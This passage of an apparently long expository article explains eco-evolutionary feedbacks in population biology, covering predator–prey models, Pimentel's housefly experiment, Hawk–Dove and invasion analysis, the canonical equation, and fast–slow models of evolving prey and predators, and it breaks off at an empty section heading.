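# Eco-evolutionary feedbacks: what happens when evolution is as fast as ecological change

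## Ecological change, evolutionary change and their speeds

Eco-evolutionary dynamics is the study of how changes in a population's size and surroundings affect its evolution, and how its evolution affects them in turn. For most of the twentieth century, ecologists studied changes in population size while evolutionary biologists studied changes in traits. Both generally assumed that evolution was too slow to matter over the years or decades an ecologist spends observing a population. Experiments since 2000, above all with rotifers (microscopic animals) and the algae they eat, have shown that this assumption is wrong for some populations, though how often it is wrong in nature is still unclear. The relative speed of ecological and evolutionary change also matters for populations of AI systems, whose behaviour can change during use and whose developers replace them every few months.

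### Numbers and traits

Population dynamics are changes over time in the number of individuals in a population. Ecological dynamics also include changes in the environment, such as in the food supply or the nutrients in a lake. A trait is any measurable feature of an organism, such as body size or the age at which it first breeds, and is heritable to the extent that offspring resemble their parents because of what they inherit. Selection occurs when individuals that differ in a trait leave different numbers of offspring. If the trait is heritable, selection changes the make-up of the next generation, and this change is evolution.

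Evolution in this sense can happen without new mutations because most populations already contain heritable differences, called standing variation, on which selection can act at once. The simplest case involves clones, which are genetically uniform lines of an asexual organism. Suppose a pond holds two clones of an alga, one that grows quickly and one that grows slowly but is hard for animals to digest. If the slow-growing clone goes from 10% of the cells to 60%, the algal population has evolved, even though no individual cell has changed.

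The average trait can also shift without evolution, through phenotypic plasticity, in which one genotype produces different traits in different environments. For example, cuttings from one plant may grow tall in shade and squat in full sun. If the plants in a field become taller, telling plasticity from evolution requires further evidence, such as growing their offspring under common conditions. Much of the older literature has this problem. In *The Newest Synthesis*, Schoener (2011) discusses 47 studies that demonstrate or imply rapid evolution and notes that 30 of them offer reasonable evidence of a genetic basis.

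Selection and population growth both result from births and deaths, but selection depends on how many offspring one type leaves relative to another, while growth depends on the absolute number. If the tough algal clone leaves four descendants per cell and the tender one leaves two, the tough clone gains ground while the whole population expands. If they leave one and 0.5 instead, the tough clone gains ground at the same rate while the population shrinks. Biologists therefore cannot tell from the strength of selection alone whether a population is growing or shrinking.

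### The ordinary predator–prey cycle

The standard starting point for population dynamics is a pair of equations that carry the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Write N for the number of prey and P for the number of predators:

dN/dt = N(a − bP)

dP/dt = P(cN − d)

Here a is the rate at which prey multiply without predators, b is the rate at which each predator kills prey, c is the rate at which eating prey produces new predators, and d is the predators' death rate. Prey increase when there are fewer than a/b predators, and predators increase when there are more than d/c prey.

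Plentiful prey feed a growing number of predators, which eat the prey down and then starve, and the prey then recover. The predators peak later than the prey because food controls how fast predators increase, and affects their number only through that rate. When prey are most numerous, the predators are multiplying fastest per head, so their numbers are still rising. They keep rising until the prey fall back to d/c, about midway between the prey's peak and trough. A cycling quantity takes a quarter of its cycle to fall from its peak to its midpoint, so the predators peak a quarter of a cycle after the prey, or about ten days later in a 40-day cycle. The quarter-cycle delay is exact for small oscillations and approximate for large, lopsided ones.

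The equations treat b as a constant, so the prey never become harder to catch, however many the predators eat. If defended prey can spread within a single cycle, b changes along with the population sizes, and the timing of the peaks can change too, as the rotifer and algae experiments later showed.

### Why the two kinds of change had separate models

Holding b constant is reasonable if prey defences take thousands of cycles to evolve, and ecologists used to believe that evolution was roughly that slow. In a 1961 textbook, the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin distinguished ecological time, on the order of ten generations of a species, from evolutionary time, which Schoener reports as half a million years. With timescales so far apart, ecologists could treat organisms as fixed, and evolutionary theorists could assume that population sizes had settled long ago.

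The way the two disciplines were organised reinforced the habit. The Modern Synthesis, which united genetics with natural selection, palaeontology and the classification of species in the 1930s and 1940s, gave evolutionary biology a common framework. Huneman (2019) observes in *How the Modern Synthesis Came to Ecology* that ecology has no such overarching theory. Pelletier, Garant and Hendry (2009) add in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics* that the delay also had a practical cause, since researchers first had to develop workable ways to measure selection, fitness and genetic variance in wild populations.

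There were also reasonable scientific grounds to expect evolution to have little effect on population size, and Schoener reports two from work by Michael Kinnison and Nelson Hairston. One is that when crowding limits a population, fast evolution need not visibly change its size. If a cliff has room for only 1,000 nests, for example, a better-adapted type of seabird can replace a worse one while the number of nesting pairs stays at 1,000.

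The other is the fossil record, in which traits change very slowly. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a rate measured over a long interval uses only the two endpoints. Among the medium ground finches of the Galápagos, large beaks predominated after dry years, when large seeds were more available, and selection then favoured small beaks after wet years. A researcher who compared the birds before and after both episodes might find almost no change. Schoener cites a review of 89 field studies which found that selection often reverses direction in this way. However, Hairston and colleagues found very low rates as well as high ones over short intervals, so a longer record mainly narrows the spread of the rates.

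### Pimentel's genetic feedback

David Pimentel, an entomologist at Cornell University, was among the first to include evolution in an explanation of population size. Pimentel (1961), in *Animal Population Regulation by the Genetic Feed-Back Mechanism*, argued that the density of a herbivore determines how strongly it selects among plants, that this selection changes the plants' genetic make-up, and that this make-up then determines how many herbivores the plants can feed. When herbivores are common, resistant plants spread and the herbivores decline. Resistance takes energy, so selection for more of it weakens as herbivores become scarce. At about the same time, the ecologist Dennis Chitty proposed that vole numbers cycle because selection favours different ways of life at different points in the cycle. According to Pelletier and colleagues, biologists later discarded Chitty's idea as a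 likely explanation of vole cycles.

Pimentel and A. Benedict Soans tested the feedback with live houseflies and artificial plants, and described the results at a 1970 meeting whose proceedings den Boer and Gradwell (1971) edited as *Dynamics of Populations*. Each cage held 100 "plants", which were upturned glass vials of sugar solution. The experimenters assigned every vial an imaginary genotype with six gene copies, and represented resistance by adding one dose of salt for each resistant copy. Over a four-day fly generation, about 79% of flies survived on plain sugar solution, 54% on solution with two doses of salt, 22% with four doses, and none with five or six. Each survivor counted as the parent of two new flies. A vial that had lost half its solution counted as dead, and the experimenters calculated the next generation of plants from the remaining vials, assuming random mating and a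 fitness penalty for resistance. In a control cage, every vial held plain sugar solution, and the flies could drain the vials completely without affecting the next generation of plants.

Resistant genes rose from 20% to between 60% and 74% within twenty generations, or eighty days. From the eighth generation to the thirtieth, the fly population averaged 55 in the evolving cage and 228 in the control. The evolving population typically ranged from 42 to 67, while the control population ranged from 127 to 295 and crashed five times over the whole run.

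The fourfold difference in density is poor evidence for the feedback, because the control flies had more to eat. The more interesting result is that the population fluctuated less in the evolving cage, where the range from low to high was about 45% of the average, compared with 74% in the control. But the control also had no salt, so separating the effect of evolving resistance from the effect of having resistant plants at all would have required a cage with a fixed mixture of salty and plain vials.

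The audience in 1970 raised other objections. Kuenen doubted that an experiment with so many built-in assumptions could support a claim about nature. Metz asked whether it showed anything that a computer simulation could not, and Pimentel replied that his simulation had needed more than 100 generations to settle, while the flies had needed only eight. Jacobs pointed out that only the plants could evolve. He thought that if the flies had been able to adapt to salt, their numbers would have ended up looking like the control. Lawton observed that communities living on dead leaves are also fairly stable, although dead leaves cannot evolve. This is a strong objection to genetic feedback as a general explanation of why animal populations stay in check, but the mechanism may still operate in particular cases.

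Solomon said that spines and plant poisons presumably took a very long time to develop, whereas thirty generations allow selection only among genetic differences that already exist, as when insects become resistant to an insecticide. Pimentel accepted that available resistance genes were probably responsible in comparable natural cases, such as the resistance of Australian rabbits to the myxomatosis virus. Such rapid evolution depends on standing variation, which limits how far it can go.

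### Fast compared with what

Whether evolution counts as "rapid" depends on how fast the ecological change around it is. Generation times range from minutes to decades, as Gingerich, a palaeontologist at the University of Michigan, points out, so absolute time is a poor measure. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can produce more than 30,000 cells in five hours, after fifteen divisions. If a resistant strain takes ten hours to become common, its evolution is slow, because the population has boomed before the strain can affect it. A shift in beak size over two or three years is fast among the Galápagos finches, because the seed supply and the number of birds change over the same period.

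Schoener quotes a definition by Hairston and colleagues, under which evolution is rapid when genetic change measurably affects ecological change happening at the same time. This makes "rapid evolution affects ecology" true by definition, so it is safer to measure the rates of evolutionary and ecological change separately. Researchers who have done so usually find that evolution is somewhat slower than population change, but by less than a factor of ten.

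### One-way effects, loops and a dispute over words

An ecological change can affect evolution without being affected in return. When soot darkened the countryside around Manchester in the nineteenth century, dark peppered moths survived better than pale ones, but this change in the moths had no effect on the soot. Pelletier and colleagues report that the dark form eventually made up more than 90% of the moths in heavily polluted areas. Evolution can also affect ecology without a demonstrated return effect. Schoener describes an experiment in which evolutionary change in evening primroses altered the number and variety of insects and other arthropods living on them.

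In an eco-evolutionary feedback, ecological change affects evolution, and that evolution affects ecology in turn. Hanna Kokko and Andrés López-Sepulcre, whom Schoener quotes on this point, require that density harm some types more than others, and that the resulting change in the mix of types alter density. If high density reduces every type's number of offspring by the same proportion, no type gains on any other and the population does not evolve.

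Researchers disagree about how broadly to define the term "eco-evolutionary". Its modern usage dates from a 2007 special issue of the journal *Functional Ecology*, according to Hendry's book *Ecoevolutionary dynamics* (2017), which takes a broad view. Fronhofer, Corenblit and colleagues list the book's five categories in *Eco-evolution from deep time to contemporary dynamics* (2022). Two are one-way effects, of ecology on evolution and of evolution on ecology. Two are broad feedbacks, which may end at a different property from the one where they started. For instance, predation might change a prey's defences, and the new defences might change the nutrients in the water. The fifth is the narrow feedback, which starts and ends at the same property. Hendry expects all five to happen in "contemporary time".

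Bassar, Coulson and colleagues (2021), in *Toward A More Precise - and Accurate - View of Eco-Evolution*, object that many studies labelled "eco-evolutionary" describe ordinary ecology or ordinary evolution, and that the label makes an old subject look new. They would reserve the term for feedbacks in which the ecological and evolutionary changes overlap in time. According to Fronhofer and colleagues, their reason is that only then do populations behave in ways that the classical models, which assume separate timescales and weak selection, cannot explain.

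Fronhofer and colleagues think this is too narrow, because in some loops both the ecological and the evolutionary change are slow. Over the Palaeozoic era, deep-rooted plants stabilised riverbanks and helped to produce winding rivers with muddy floodplains, and further kinds of plant evolved in the new habitats on those floodplains. This is a feedback in the ordinary sense of the word, and it took many millions of years. Govaert, Fronhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks*, find that theoretical models have included such loops for nearly a century, often without assuming that evolution is rapid.

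Much of the disagreement can be resolved by treating the existence of a feedback loop and the speeds of its ecological and evolutionary halves as separate facts. The riverbank plants then count as a feedback even though they differ from rotifers and algae. Bassar and colleagues still have the stronger argument about one-way effects, since the term "natural selection" already covers cases like the peppered moth.

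A fast feedback loop is much harder to demonstrate than to define. In 2007 Gregor Fussmann and colleagues, whose review Schoener summarises, asked for a record of population numbers over several generations, a record of genetic change over the same period, a plausible mechanism linking the two, and a control in which evolution could not affect the numbers. No study they found met all four conditions. Eight studies, including Pimentel's work, came close, and six of the eight were done in the laboratory.

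## Predictions that assume evolution is slow

Most mathematical predictions about where evolution leads rely on a separation of timescales, the assumption that population sizes settle before traits have changed noticeably. A theorist can then calculate population sizes with the traits fixed, and then determine which new types could spread. The two main results of this approach are the evolutionarily stable strategy, which describes where evolution could stop, and an equation for how fast a trait changes.

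### The Hawk–Dove game

The standard introductory example is a contest between two animals over a prize, such as a feeding site, that adds 2 to the winner's reproductive success. A "hawk" fights until it wins or suffers an injury that subtracts 4. A "dove" threatens but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 1 each on average.

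Suppose a share p of the population are hawks and animals meet at random. The average payoffs are:

hawk: −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

dove: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

The two payoffs are equal when p, the share of hawks, is 0.5. Hawks do better than doves below that share and worse above it, so selection pushes the share back to one half. Whenever the harm from a fight exceeds the value of the prize, the balanced share of hawks is the prize's value divided by the harm, here 2/4.

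John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the general concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in 1973. An ESS is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. In this game the ESS is to fight in half of all contests. Every strategy earns 0.5 against opponents who do so, so a rare mutant that fights with some other probability q neither gains nor loses at first. Against a mutant, however, the ESS earns 1.5 − 2q, while another mutant earns 1 − 2q². The ESS therefore earns 2(q − 0.5)² more, which is positive for every q other than 0.5.

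An ESS need not be good for the population. Animals at the ESS earn 0.5 on average. They would earn 1 if they were all doves, but a lone hawk among them would then earn 2, and hawks would spread. Mellard and Ballantyne (2014), in *Conflict between dynamical and evolutionary stability in simple ecosystems*, found a similar result in a model of a nutrient, a producer that takes it up and a herbivore. Producers that took up the nutrient faster were also easier to graze, and herbivores that grazed faster also died sooner. When both species evolved to their ESS, the ecosystem returned to equilibrium after a disturbance substantially more slowly than it could have with other traits.

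The Hawk–Dove calculation includes neither time nor population size. The prize and the cost are constants, like the predators' kill rate in the Lotka–Volterra equations. The calculation does not establish whether a population still settles at 0.5 if many of its members change strategy at once.

### Invasion analysis, step by step

Invasion analysis extends this reasoning to populations whose sizes matter. It starts with a population of one type, the resident, and lets its numbers settle. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, use a model in which each individual of type x gives birth at rate B(x), dies at rate D(x), and suffers extra deaths from competition. If C(x, x) is the extra death rate that each resident imposes on another, births balance deaths at a population size of

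N(x) = [B(x) − D(x)] / C(x, x)

If residents have a yearly per-capita birth rate of 3 and death rate of 1, and each resident adds 0.002 to the yearly death rate of the others, their number settles at (3 − 1)/0.002 = 1,000.

The next step introduces a single mutant of type y and calculates its invasion fitness, which is the growth rate of a rare new type in the environment set by the established types:

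s(y, x) = B(y) − D(y) − C(y, x) N(x)

The population size in this formula includes only the residents, because a rare mutant has almost no effect on crowding. Suppose the mutant has the same birth rate and a slightly higher basic death rate of 1.2, but suffers less from crowding, which adds 0.0015 per resident to its death rate. Its invasion fitness is 3 − 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.3 per year, so its numbers tend to grow. The residents' growth rate is zero because their population has settled.

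A lone mutant with positive invasion fitness may still die before it reproduces. Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution*, calculate its chance of escaping early extinction as one minus the ratio of its death rate to its birth rate. For this mutant, the chance is 1 − 2.7/3, or 10%.

If the mutant becomes established, the theorist then asks whether the old type could grow when rare. Suppose each mutant adds 0.0015 to the death rate of other mutants, so that their population settles at 1,200. If each mutant also adds 0.002 to the death rate of the old type, the old type's growth rate is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so it dies out and the mutant becomes the new resident. If each adds only 0.001, the growth rate is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the two types coexist because each can recover from low numbers. In either case, the population settles again, and the theorist repeats the procedure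 when another mutant appears.

### Stable once reached, but can evolution reach it?

Repeating this procedure over many small mutations moves the resident trait in the direction that raises invasion fitness. The selection gradient is the slope of invasion fitness with respect to the mutant's trait, measured at the resident's trait value. When the gradient is positive, mutants with slightly larger trait values take over, and when it is negative, those with slightly smaller values do. In *Evolutionarily Singular Strategies and the Adaptive Growth and Branching*, Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1996) call a trait value where the gradient is zero a singular strategy.

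A singular strategy x* is an ESS, at least against small mutations, if a mutant's invasion fitness peaks at x* when the residents are also at x*. It is convergence stable if residents on either side of it give way to mutants slightly closer to it, so that small steps lead towards it. In terms of second derivatives at x*, the conditions are:

ESS: ∂²s/∂y² < 0

convergence stability: ∂²s/∂x² > ∂²s/∂y²

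Geritz and colleagues emphasise that a strategy can meet either condition without the other. Two made-up formulas, both with the singular strategy at zero, show how.

If a mutant with trait y has invasion fitness s(y, x) = (y − x)(2x − y) among residents with trait x, then 0 is an ESS, because every mutant's fitness among residents at 0 is −y², which is negative. But when the residents are at 1, a mutant at 1.1 has an invasion fitness of 0.09 and a mutant at 0.9 has −0.11, so the population evolves away from 0. A population that starts at 0 therefore stays there, but one that starts elsewhere does not reach it by small steps. Dieckmann and Law report that Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund named such strategies "Garden of Eden" configurations.

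Another example is s(y, x) = (y − x)(y − 2x). With residents at 1, a mutant at 0.9 has an invasion fitness of 0.11 and one at 1.1 has −0.09, so the population evolves towards 0. When residents are at 0, a mutant's invasion fitness is y², so mutants on both sides can invade. Types at −0.1 and 0.1 can each invade the other, so they coexist and then evolve apart, which is called evolutionary branching. It could happen among seed-eaters if medium-sized seeds are the most plentiful. Selection first favours medium mouthparts, but when every individual eats medium seeds, mutants suited to slightly smaller or larger seeds face less competition.

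The Hawk–Dove ESS is convergence stable. In a population that fights with probability p, a mutant that fights with probability q has a payoff advantage of (q − p)(1 − 2p). The selection gradient is therefore 1 − 2p, which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it, so selection moves the population toward the ESS at p = 1/2.

### The canonical equation

Dieckmann and Law worked out how fast a trait should move under these assumptions. They treated evolution as a random walk in which each step is a successful takeover by a mutant. In simulations of a predator and its prey whose traits both evolved, they ran the process ten times from each of five starting points. The runs took different paths because mutations are random, but selection kept them fairly close together and brought both species towards the same equilibrium. The average path approximately follows what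 is now called the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics:

dx/dt = ½ × μ × σ² × N(x) × ∂s/∂y

with the last term, the selection gradient, measured at y = x.

- μ is the mutation rate, meaning the fraction of births that produce a mutant. It is not a rate per year. The birth rate itself cancels out, because more births supply more mutants but, for a given growth advantage, each mutant then has a smaller chance of escaping early extinction.
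- σ² is the variance of the mutations' effects on the trait. Step size counts twice because a larger step in the right direction moves the trait further and also gives the mutant a better chance of survival.
- N(x) is the equilibrium population size. A population twice as large produces twice as many mutants.
- The selection gradient gives the direction of change and the strength of selection.
- The factor of ½ is there because mutations are equally likely to go either way, and those in the wrong direction die out.

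For example, a population might contain 10,000 asexual water fleas, in which one birth in ten million carries a mutation that changes body length, typically by 0.1 mm, and an extra millimetre raises the yearly growth rate by 0.5. Under the canonical equation, body length then changes by ½ × 10⁻⁷ × 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 0.0000025 mm per year, or one millimetre in 400,000 years. Average length could change within a season if the population already contained long and short clones, but the equation has no term for standing variation.

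In a community of several species, each species has its own canonical equation, and its gradient depends on the other species' traits. Dieckmann and Law point out that the signs of the gradients may then not be enough to predict where evolution ends, and that the species' mutation rates and step sizes can also affect the outcome.

### Where slowness enters

The method assumes slow evolution most directly by using N(x), a population size that has already settled. More precisely, the residents must be at their ecological attractor, the state to which their numbers return after a disturbance. If the attractor is a regular cycle, the theorist averages the mutant's growth over the whole cycle. The method excludes mutants whose fate depends on the particular boom or crash in which they appear.

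Mutations must also be rare enough for one takeover to finish before the next successful mutant arrives. Bovier and Kraut show that in a population of about K individuals, the fraction of births with a mutation must be far below 1/(K ln K). This is because a mutant with a fixed advantage needs a time proportional to ln K to take over, and a larger population produces more mutants. The bound is one in 7,000 for a population of 1,000, and one in 14 million for a population of a million. Only mutations that change the trait count towards it, but it is still hard for a large population of microbes to meet.

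The canonical equation also requires small mutational steps, so that invasion fitness is approximately linear near the resident trait. Small steps make the timing requirement stricter, because a mutant with a slight advantage takes over slowly. Bovier and Kraut prove that the equation still holds if other mutants appear during a takeover, provided that none of them succeeds. The steps also cannot be too small. A population of a million fluctuates randomly by roughly a thousand individuals, or 0.1%, which can obscure any smaller advantage.

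Rare mutations and small steps together keep the number of types low. Away from singular strategies, one of the two competing types dies out, leaving only the other. Two types may coexist near a branching point, and a few more may join them later, but the method never involves a broad mixture of types that all change in frequency at once.

Ecological and evolutionary timescales can remain somewhat separate even if mutants are always present. Bovier and Kraut analyse populations so large that every mutation is always present in a small number of individuals, so evolution is delayed only by the time these mutants take to multiply. If mutants start at a millionth of the population and grow at 0.3 per year, they need about 46 years to become common. Starting a thousand times more common, at a thousandth of the population, only halves this to 23 years. The gap between the two timescales is then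 decades instead of hundreds of millennia.

### What the assumption buys, and when to trust it

These restrictions let a theorist describe each species by one number, its current trait value, instead of following the abundance of every type. This is much simpler. According to Bovier and Kraut, mathematicians have not fully analysed the general Lotka–Volterra equations for four or more types, and with five or more the abundances can behave in arbitrarily complicated ways. The method also needs little genetic information. Geritz and colleagues consider this a major advantage of the ESS because biologists often do not know which genes affect a trait. They also note that its predictions largely agree with those of genetic models where the two can be compared.

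Hans Metz, a founder of adaptive dynamics, concedes in an essay quoted by Bovier and Kraut that the separation of timescales "holds good only rather rarely". He defends the assumption because it gives fair approximations if people apply it selectively and do not look too closely. This seems right for predicting where a trait ends up in the long run. If the trait and the population sizes all settle, they settle where births balance deaths and the selection gradient is zero, however fast they changed along the way. But fast evolution can prevent them from settling. Mellard and Ballantyne mention that in models like theirs, producers and herbivores can cycle indefinitely if one evolves much faster than the other, and they set the two mutation rates equal in their own simulations.

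The approximation is much weaker for questions about the next few generations, particularly in a varied population. In *Multimorph Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Lion, Boots and Sasaki (2022) divide a population into clusters of similar individuals to separate two kinds of evolutionary change that can happen at different speeds. The average trait within a narrow cluster changes slowly because there is little variation for selection to act on, but the clusters' shares of the population can change as fast as the population's size does. If the clusters differ widely, the average trait of the whole population can change just as fast.

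The pond with two algal clones is one such case. For the tough clone to go from 10% of the cells to 60%, its ratio to the tender clone must rise from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. If it outgrows the tender clone by 0.3 per day while predators are common, this takes ln(13.5)/0.3, or about nine days. In a predator–prey cycle of 40 days, the predators' food would become harder to digest while their numbers were still rising, and a model of the pond would have to use the current population sizes instead of N(x).

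## Models in which traits and population sizes change together

The canonical equation uses N(x), the size at which a population with trait x would eventually settle. Models of faster evolution use the population's current size, and selection in them acts on existing trait differences rather than on new mutations. The standard version comes from quantitative genetics, the study of measurable traits, such as body length, that depend on many genes.

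### The basic equations

Let w(y, x, N) be the per-capita growth rate of an individual with trait value y in a population with mean trait x and current size N. The population size and the mean trait then change together:

dN/dt = N × w(x, x, N)

dx/dt = V × ∂w/∂y, measured at y = x

V is the heritable variance of the trait, and ∂w/∂y is the selection gradient. The second equation is easiest to derive for clones. Clones that grow faster than average become a larger share of the population, so the mean trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the clones' traits and their growth rates. If growth rate increases linearly with the trait, this covariance is V times the slope.

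Standing variation greatly speeds up evolution in the earlier example of water fleas, whose yearly growth rate rises by 0.5 per extra millimetre of body length. When evolution depended on new mutations, their average length changed by 0.0000025 mm per year. If heritable differences give body length a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, V is 0.04 and the average changes by 0.02 mm per year, 8,000 times as fast.

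In *Evolutionarily induced alternative states and coexistence in systems with apparent competition*, Schreiber and Patel (2015) explain that this approach assumes the trait has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with constant variance, so the mean is enough to describe the whole distribution. They don't expect the variance to stay constant over long periods, but they cite numerical work by Turelli and Barton in which the normal approximation accurately predicted the mean and variance under a wide range of genetic assumptions.

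All the variance in a trait can affect the ecology, though only the heritable part speeds up evolution. In Schreiber and Patel's model, one predator species eats two prey species, and a predator's attack rate on each follows a bell curve that peaks at the best trait value for catching that prey. In their example, the curve has a width of 0.4 and the predators' trait has a standard deviation of 0.3. A predator population whose mean trait is at the optimum then attacks at only 80% of the maximum rate, because most individuals are slightly off the optimum. This loss is the same whether the differences are inherited or come from upbringing. To change the speed of evolution alone, Schreiber and Patel therefore hold the total variance fixed and vary the heritability, the inherited fraction of that variance.

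The predators' mean trait also affects which species survive. In the same example, when predators specialise on the stronger prey species, the weaker one survives only if the trait values best for catching each prey are more than about 0.75 apart. If these values are very far apart, a predator with an intermediate trait catches neither prey well. Whether the predators survive may then depend on their starting trait and numbers, which cannot happen in this model when the trait is fixed.

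### Prey that evolve to escape

Abrams and Matsuda (1997), in *Prey adaptation as a cause of predator-prey cycles*, applied the approach to prey whose evolving trait determines how easily predators catch them. Cortez (2018), in *Genetic variation determines which feedbacks drive and alter predator–prey eco-evolutionary cycles*, gives an example of such a model. With N prey, P predators and a mean prey defence of x, it becomes:

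dN/dt = N × [g(x)(1 − N/K) − A(x)P / (1 + A(x)hN)]

dP/dt = P × [eA(x)N / (1 + A(x)hN) − m]

dx/dt = V × [g′(x)(1 − N/K) − A′(x)P / (1 + A(x)hN)]

- g(x) is the prey's growth rate without predators or crowding, and K is the number of prey that the habitat can support.
- A(x) is the predators' attack rate, and h is the time a predator needs to handle each prey it catches.
- e is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate.
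- g′(x) and A′(x) are slopes. Both are negative, because defence slows reproduction and makes prey harder to catch. In the last equation, the first term is therefore the cost of defence and the second is its benefit.

Handling time matters because predators cannot hunt while handling prey. Suppose A is 0.02 per day and the handling time h is half a day. With 100 prey, each predator eats one per day, so each prey faces a 1% daily risk from each predator. With 300 prey, each predator eats only 1.5 per day, and the risk falls to 0.5%. This safety in numbers can make the population unstable even without evolution.

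The selection gradient in the last equation measures an individual's advantage over other prey. An individual's defence affects its own risk but has almost no effect on how much time predators have to hunt, so Cortez differentiates only the attack rate in the numerator. Differentiating the growth rate of the whole population would give a smaller benefit, because a predator that fails to catch a defended animal has more time to catch its neighbours. With 100 prey in the example above, the benefit would be half as large.

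Yamamichi, Ellner and Hairston (2023) point out in *Beyond simple adaptation* that some studies use the population's growth rate. The equations in those studies move the trait in whichever direction raises per-capita growth under current conditions. But actual selection can lower growth, as it does when hawks spread among doves in the hawk-dove game, and can even drive a population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide.

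In Abrams and Matsuda's models, the effect of evolution on stability depends on how each predator's consumption changes with the number of prey. If consumption rises in proportion to prey numbers (h = 0), the evolution of prey vulnerability always promotes stability. If consumption levels off, evolution can produce lasting cycles or chaos in a system that would be stable if traits were fixed. This happens only if adaptation is fast enough or predator births and deaths are slow enough.

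Evolution can also remove a cycle that would occur if traits were fixed. When it does not, selection makes the prey easier to catch, which destabilises the populations further. Abrams and Matsuda studied both a single prey population with heritable differences in vulnerability and two competing prey populations that reproduce separately. Lasting cycles can arise in both cases. Later models with two prey clones are of the second type.

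In *Prey-predator cycle and adaptive change*, Matsuda explains the instability by distinguishing prey that are off their guard, which predators can catch, from the total prey population. Predator growth depends on the catchable prey, so the number of catchable prey peaks a quarter of a cycle before the number of predators, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations. The total number of prey can peak at a different time if the prey's defences are also changing.

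### One equilibrium, two speeds

A model with one population size and one trait is enough to show how the speed of evolution affects stability. Let n and z be small deviations of the population size and the mean trait from their equilibrium values. Near the equilibrium, their rates of change are approximately linear:

dn/dt = a × n + b × z

dz/dt = V × (c × n + d × z)

The letters a to d have new meanings here. If a is positive, a surplus of individuals grows by itself. If d is positive, selection pushes a trait that has moved away from equilibrium even further from it. The other two numbers, b (the trait's effect on population growth) and c (the population's effect on selection), link the equations.

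The Jacobian matrix, which collects these effects, has rows (a, b) and (Vc, Vd). Small deviations from the equilibrium die out if the matrix's trace, a + Vd, is negative and its determinant, V(ad − bc), is positive. V can affect the equilibrium's stability but not its position.

Suppose first that a = 0.2, d = −1 and bc = −1. The determinant is 0.8V, which is always positive, and the trace is 0.2 − V. The equilibrium is therefore unstable when V is below 0.2 and stable when V is above 0.2. A small disturbance starts an oscillation that doubles in size every 14 units of time when V = 0.1, and halves in size every 14 units when V = 0.3. Without evolution, the population would move away from this equilibrium, but evolution brings it back if it is fast enough.

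If a = −0.2, d = 0.1 and bc = −1, the determinant is 0.98V and the trace is −0.2 + 0.1V, so the equilibrium is stable when V is below 2 and unstable when V is above 2. The population would return to equilibrium if the trait were held fixed, but the trait would move away from equilibrium if population size were held fixed. The change in population size reverses selection on the trait in time if evolution is slow. With fast evolution, the reversal comes too late and the oscillations grow.

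The method of the previous section can find only the second equilibrium, because it requires the population to settle while the trait is fixed, which happens only if a is negative. The population size then follows the trait as n = −(b/a)z, and the trait changes at a rate of V(d − bc/a)z, or −4.9Vz in this example. The trait therefore returns to its equilibrium, which is convergence stable. But this calculation cannot detect the instability at V = 3, because it assumes that the population has always settled. In the first example, a is positive, so the method would rule out an equilibrium that fast evolution makes stable.

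The thresholds of 0.2 and 2 have no general meaning, because they depend on the units of time and of the trait. To apply the test to a real population, a biologist would need estimates of all four effects and of V.

### When evolution is faster than ecology

The opposite simplification assumes that the trait settles before the population sizes change noticeably. In the first example above, setting c × n + d × z to zero gives z = c × n, because d is −1. Since bc is −1, the population equation becomes dn/dt = (0.2 + bc)n = −0.8n, which correctly predicts stability for large V. The simplification fails in the second example, where the trait does not settle when the population size is fixed.

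In 2010, Michael Cortez and Stephen Ellner applied this idea to predators and prey, using the theory of fast–slow systems. In the talk *Rapid clonal evolution and food web dynamics*, researchers at Cornell University described how such methods reduce a model with evolving prey to two variables, the numbers of predators and prey. *A predator-2 prey fast-slow dynamical system for rapid predator evolution* (Piltz, Veerman and colleagues, 2016) reports that Cortez and Ellner's version could preserve the qualitative behaviour of a model in which evolution and population change ran at the same speed. It also reproduced the out-of-phase cycles from the rotifer experiments, which the corresponding model without rapid evolution did not.

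Piltz and colleagues studied a predator whose diet evolves. Let q be the predators' preference for the first of two prey species, so that they eat only that species when q is 1 and only the other when q is 0. After a change of units, their equations are:

dN₁/dt = (1 − qP)N₁

dN₂/dt = (r − (1 − q)P)N₂

dP/dt = m(qN₁ + (1 − q)N₂ − 1)P

ε × dq/dt = q(1 − q)(N₁ − N₂)

The second prey species grows more slowly than the first, so r is between 0 and 1. A small ε means fast evolution. When the first prey species is more common, the predators quickly come to eat almost nothing else. The second species then multiplies without predation until it is more common than the first, and the predators eventually switch to it.

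The predators switch some time after the second species overtakes the first, because the factor q(1 − q), which represents heritable variance, almost disappears once they have specialised. According to the last equation, the logarithm of q/(1 − q) changes at a rate of (N₁ − N₂)/ε. It rises while the first species is more common and must fall by the same amount before the diet is evenly mixed again. If the first species was ahead by 0.5 units on average for ten units of time, the second must be ahead by 1 unit for five before the predators switch. This delay does not depend on ε, so it remains however fast evolution is.

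Piltz and colleagues proved that the model has a family of cycles if evolution is fast enough. In their simulations, cycles with similar shapes and timing persisted when evolution and population change had comparable speeds. This supports using the fast limit as an approximation for this model, but the model assumes unlimited food for the prey and an extremely small reserve of variation. For example, if q is the share of predators that eat the first prey species and ε is 0.1, the share that eat the second falls to about 2 × 10⁻²² before recovering, which is too small for that type to survive in any real population.

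Cortez thinks evolution is unlikely to be much faster than ecological change in nature, but he considers that limit useful for drawing conclusions about intermediate speeds. In *Evolutionary and plastic phenotypic change can be just as fast*, Grosklos and Cortez (2020) conclude that traits can change as fast as population densities. When the two speeds are comparable, neither the limit of much faster evolution nor the limit of much slower evolution is strictly correct.

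### The amount of variation

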